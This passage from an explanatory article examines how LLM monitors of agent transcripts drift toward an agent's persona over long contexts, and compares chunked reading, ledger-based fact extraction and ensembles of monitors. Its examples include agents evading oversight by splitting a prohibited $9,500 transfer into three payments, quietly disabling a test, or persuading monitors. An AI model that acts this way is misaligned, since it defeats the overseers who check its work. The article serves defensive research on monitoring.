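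These reminders wore off quickly, while Ding and colleagues' anchor still worked after 100 further messages. This is probably because the anchor stayed in the context, whereas Leins and colleagues removed each reminder after one reply. Their student was also losing an assigned character, so it probably drifted towards the default persona. A monitor that picks up an agent's character drifts away from its default persona, and reminders might be more or less effective against that.

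### Does drift stop by itself?

If drift levels off, a developer needs to worry less about very long transcripts. According to Leins and colleagues, *Drift No More?* (Dongre and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's divergence settles at a bounded level and that goal reminders at fixed turns reduce it. The paper measures how far the model's outputs diverge from an outside standard of behaviour consistent with its goal, which is closer to goal drift than to persona drift.

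A simple model shows how a limit could arise. It is an illustration and not the equation from that study. Let d be the amount of drift. At each step, the context adds a push s, and the model's training pulls it back by a fraction r of the current drift:

new d = (1 − r) · d + s

Drift (d) stops growing when the pull (rd) equals the push (s), which happens at d = s/r. With s = 0.1 and r = 0.2, the limit is 0.5, and drift that starts at zero reaches about 0.45 after ten steps. If a reminder halves the push, it also halves the limit.

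The result assumes a constant push. If the model's own drifted replies push it further, by an extra k · d at each step, the limit becomes s/(r − k). With k = 0.1 the limit doubles to 1, and once k reaches 0.2 there is no limit. For a monitor that writes only one short verdict, k should be close to zero, but it could be higher for one that gives running verdicts.

Evidence from coding sessions is consistent with drift reaching a limit early. Across 57 sessions, Ding and colleagues found that drift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly after that. Most of these measurements used only about 30,000 characters of the session, which alone could keep drift level. But when they used the whole session up to each point, the drift gap changed by only 0.01 from start to end, with a margin of error of about 0.18 either way.

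Leins and colleagues' simulated students kept changing until the conversations ended. Without reminders, the total score fell by roughly 8 points between the first two ratings and then by about 2.4 points per interval. The simple model predicts this slowdown, but the decline had to slow eventually anyway because the total can't go below zero.

Drift can be harmful even if it has a limit, because the limit can be high, as Claude Opus 5's large drift gap suggests. Showing the monitor less text may not prevent drift either, because drift can start early. Claude Haiku 4.5's manner had changed after five steps of a session, and no useful part of a transcript is much shorter than that.

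### Reading in parts

Shorter inputs may still help a monitor lose less information, and using a new context for each part of a transcript at least stops drift in one part from carrying over to the next. Suppose a monitor reads a 300,000-token transcript in ten parts, each in a new context. If a furious exchange in the third part makes the monitor harsh, it will still start the fourth with its default persona.

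Splitting a transcript loses the connections between its parts. In one of Yang and colleagues' categories, an agent replaces a prohibited transfer of $9,500 with three payments of $3,100. If each payment falls in a different part, each looks ordinary. The monitor may also wrongly flag an action in the ninth part because the user authorised it in the first. False alarms also add up across parts. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless parts and these errors are independent, it flags 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of harmless ten-part transcripts.

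Giving the monitor a summary of the earlier parts would restore some of the connections but, like compaction, it could also preserve the agent's manner.

### Collecting facts before judging

Another approach is to extract the facts with one prompt and judge them with another. A model told to act as a log parser reads the full transcript and lists the relevant events, such as each payment and its recipient. Yang and colleagues call this list a *ledger*. A second prompt contains only the ledger and asks for a suspicion score. Using this method, they restored Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion gap in most categories of very long transcripts.

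The method helped the weakest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the least. All seven Claude models improved at noticing when an agent broke an explicit restriction, such as paying from the wrong budget, but Haiku gained little in the more complex categories. Neutral language stopped the models from refusing to examine the split payments, but it sometimes made the payments look so routine that the judge gave them low scores.

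The ledger protects the judge from persona drift because the judge never sees the agent's pages of cheerful explanation. The log parser still reads everything, so it could drift. A parser that had adopted the agent's outlook might record the disabled test as tidying up, or leave it out. A program could check that every action in the ledger occurs in the transcript, but omissions are harder to catch.

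Yang and colleagues' parser also had a separate prompt for each type of violation, which specified what to look for. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, removed this advantage. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, wrote a ledger of each transcript before it received any rules. The same model then used only the ledger to check rules such as "do not email anyone the user didn't mention". Some of the 900 transcripts came from much stronger agents, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the setup is unusually close to that of a weak monitor.

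Judging from ledgers was significantly more accurate than rereading the transcript on four of eight sets of rules, and not significantly different on the others. On rules that combined several facts, the area under the curve was 0.777 with ledgers, 0.706 when the same model reread the transcript, and 0.713 when a 31-billion-parameter model did. Checking eight rules took about a fifth of the tokens. The larger model did better on rules that required counting orders or adding up amounts. Ledgers failed when the evidence was deep inside long tool outputs or depended on a message's content, and when they didn't record who had acted.

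When Nagarajan and colleagues had the small model list the relevant actions before judging the full transcript, it scored 0.772 on the rules that combined facts, against 0.780 with ledgers. Most of the improvement from ledgers therefore seems to come from collecting the facts first, and hiding the transcript from the judge seems to add little. If the agent's voice had been distorting the judge's verdicts, hiding the transcript should have helped more. However, these transcripts had a median length of about 28,000 tokens or less, and the researchers did not measure manner.

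A program can extract some facts without a model, which rules out persona drift at that stage. In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) describe a system that turns an agent's log into a compact view of its goal, unfinished calls, errors and changed files. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 questions about 12 real sessions. With the compact view, Sonnet's accuracy was 0.87 and Haiku's was 0.85, compared with 0.48 when Sonnet read the raw log.

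However, that comparison favours the view. The model reading the raw log was given only the last 100,000 characters, so it could not have seen most of a long session. On questions about which files the agent had touched, accuracy was at most 0.20 from the raw log and nearly 1 from the view, but the raw log was good enough for questions about the user's latest request. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also wrote the questions to match the fields in the view, and acknowledge that the program could answer them almost perfectly without the model. All the questions were about the state of the run. A list of changed files would lead a monitor to the disabled test, but the monitor would still have to decide whether disabling it was acceptable.

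### Several readers

A developer can also have several monitors read the same transcript and investigate if any of them raises an alarm. This helps less if the monitors tend to make mistakes on the same transcripts. For example, if three monitors each missed 10% of bad transcripts, and their misses were independent, only 0.1% of bad transcripts would get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that something in 5% of the bad transcripts, such as a very persuasive agent, raises each monitor's miss rate to 80%. For the overall rate to stay at 10%, each must miss about 6.3% of the rest, since 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.063 ≈ 0.1. If their errors are otherwise independent, the share that all three miss is

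0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.063³ ≈ 0.0256 + 0.0002 ≈ 2.6%

Each monitor is as accurate as before, but the group misses about 26 times as many bad transcripts. Adding two more monitors would lower the group's miss rate only to about 1.6%, and would add to the false alarms, which are already considerable with three. If three monitors each independently flag 5% of harmless transcripts, about 14% of harmless transcripts will be flagged by at least one.

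Running the same model three times on the same transcript removes errors caused by random variation in its answers. It helps much less with persona drift, because all three runs read the transcript that causes the drift. Different models should share fewer of these errors, since Ding and colleagues found that the same coding session shifted some models strongly and left others almost unchanged. Giving monitors different inputs may also help, such as the full transcript for one and only a ledger for another.

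The developer can measure how often monitors miss the same transcripts by testing them on transcripts whose correct verdicts are known. If three monitors each had a 10% miss rate and erred independently, all three would miss an average of 0.2 out of 200 bad transcripts. With the shared cause, they would all miss about five. The transcripts that every monitor missed are also the best place to start looking for whatever misled them.
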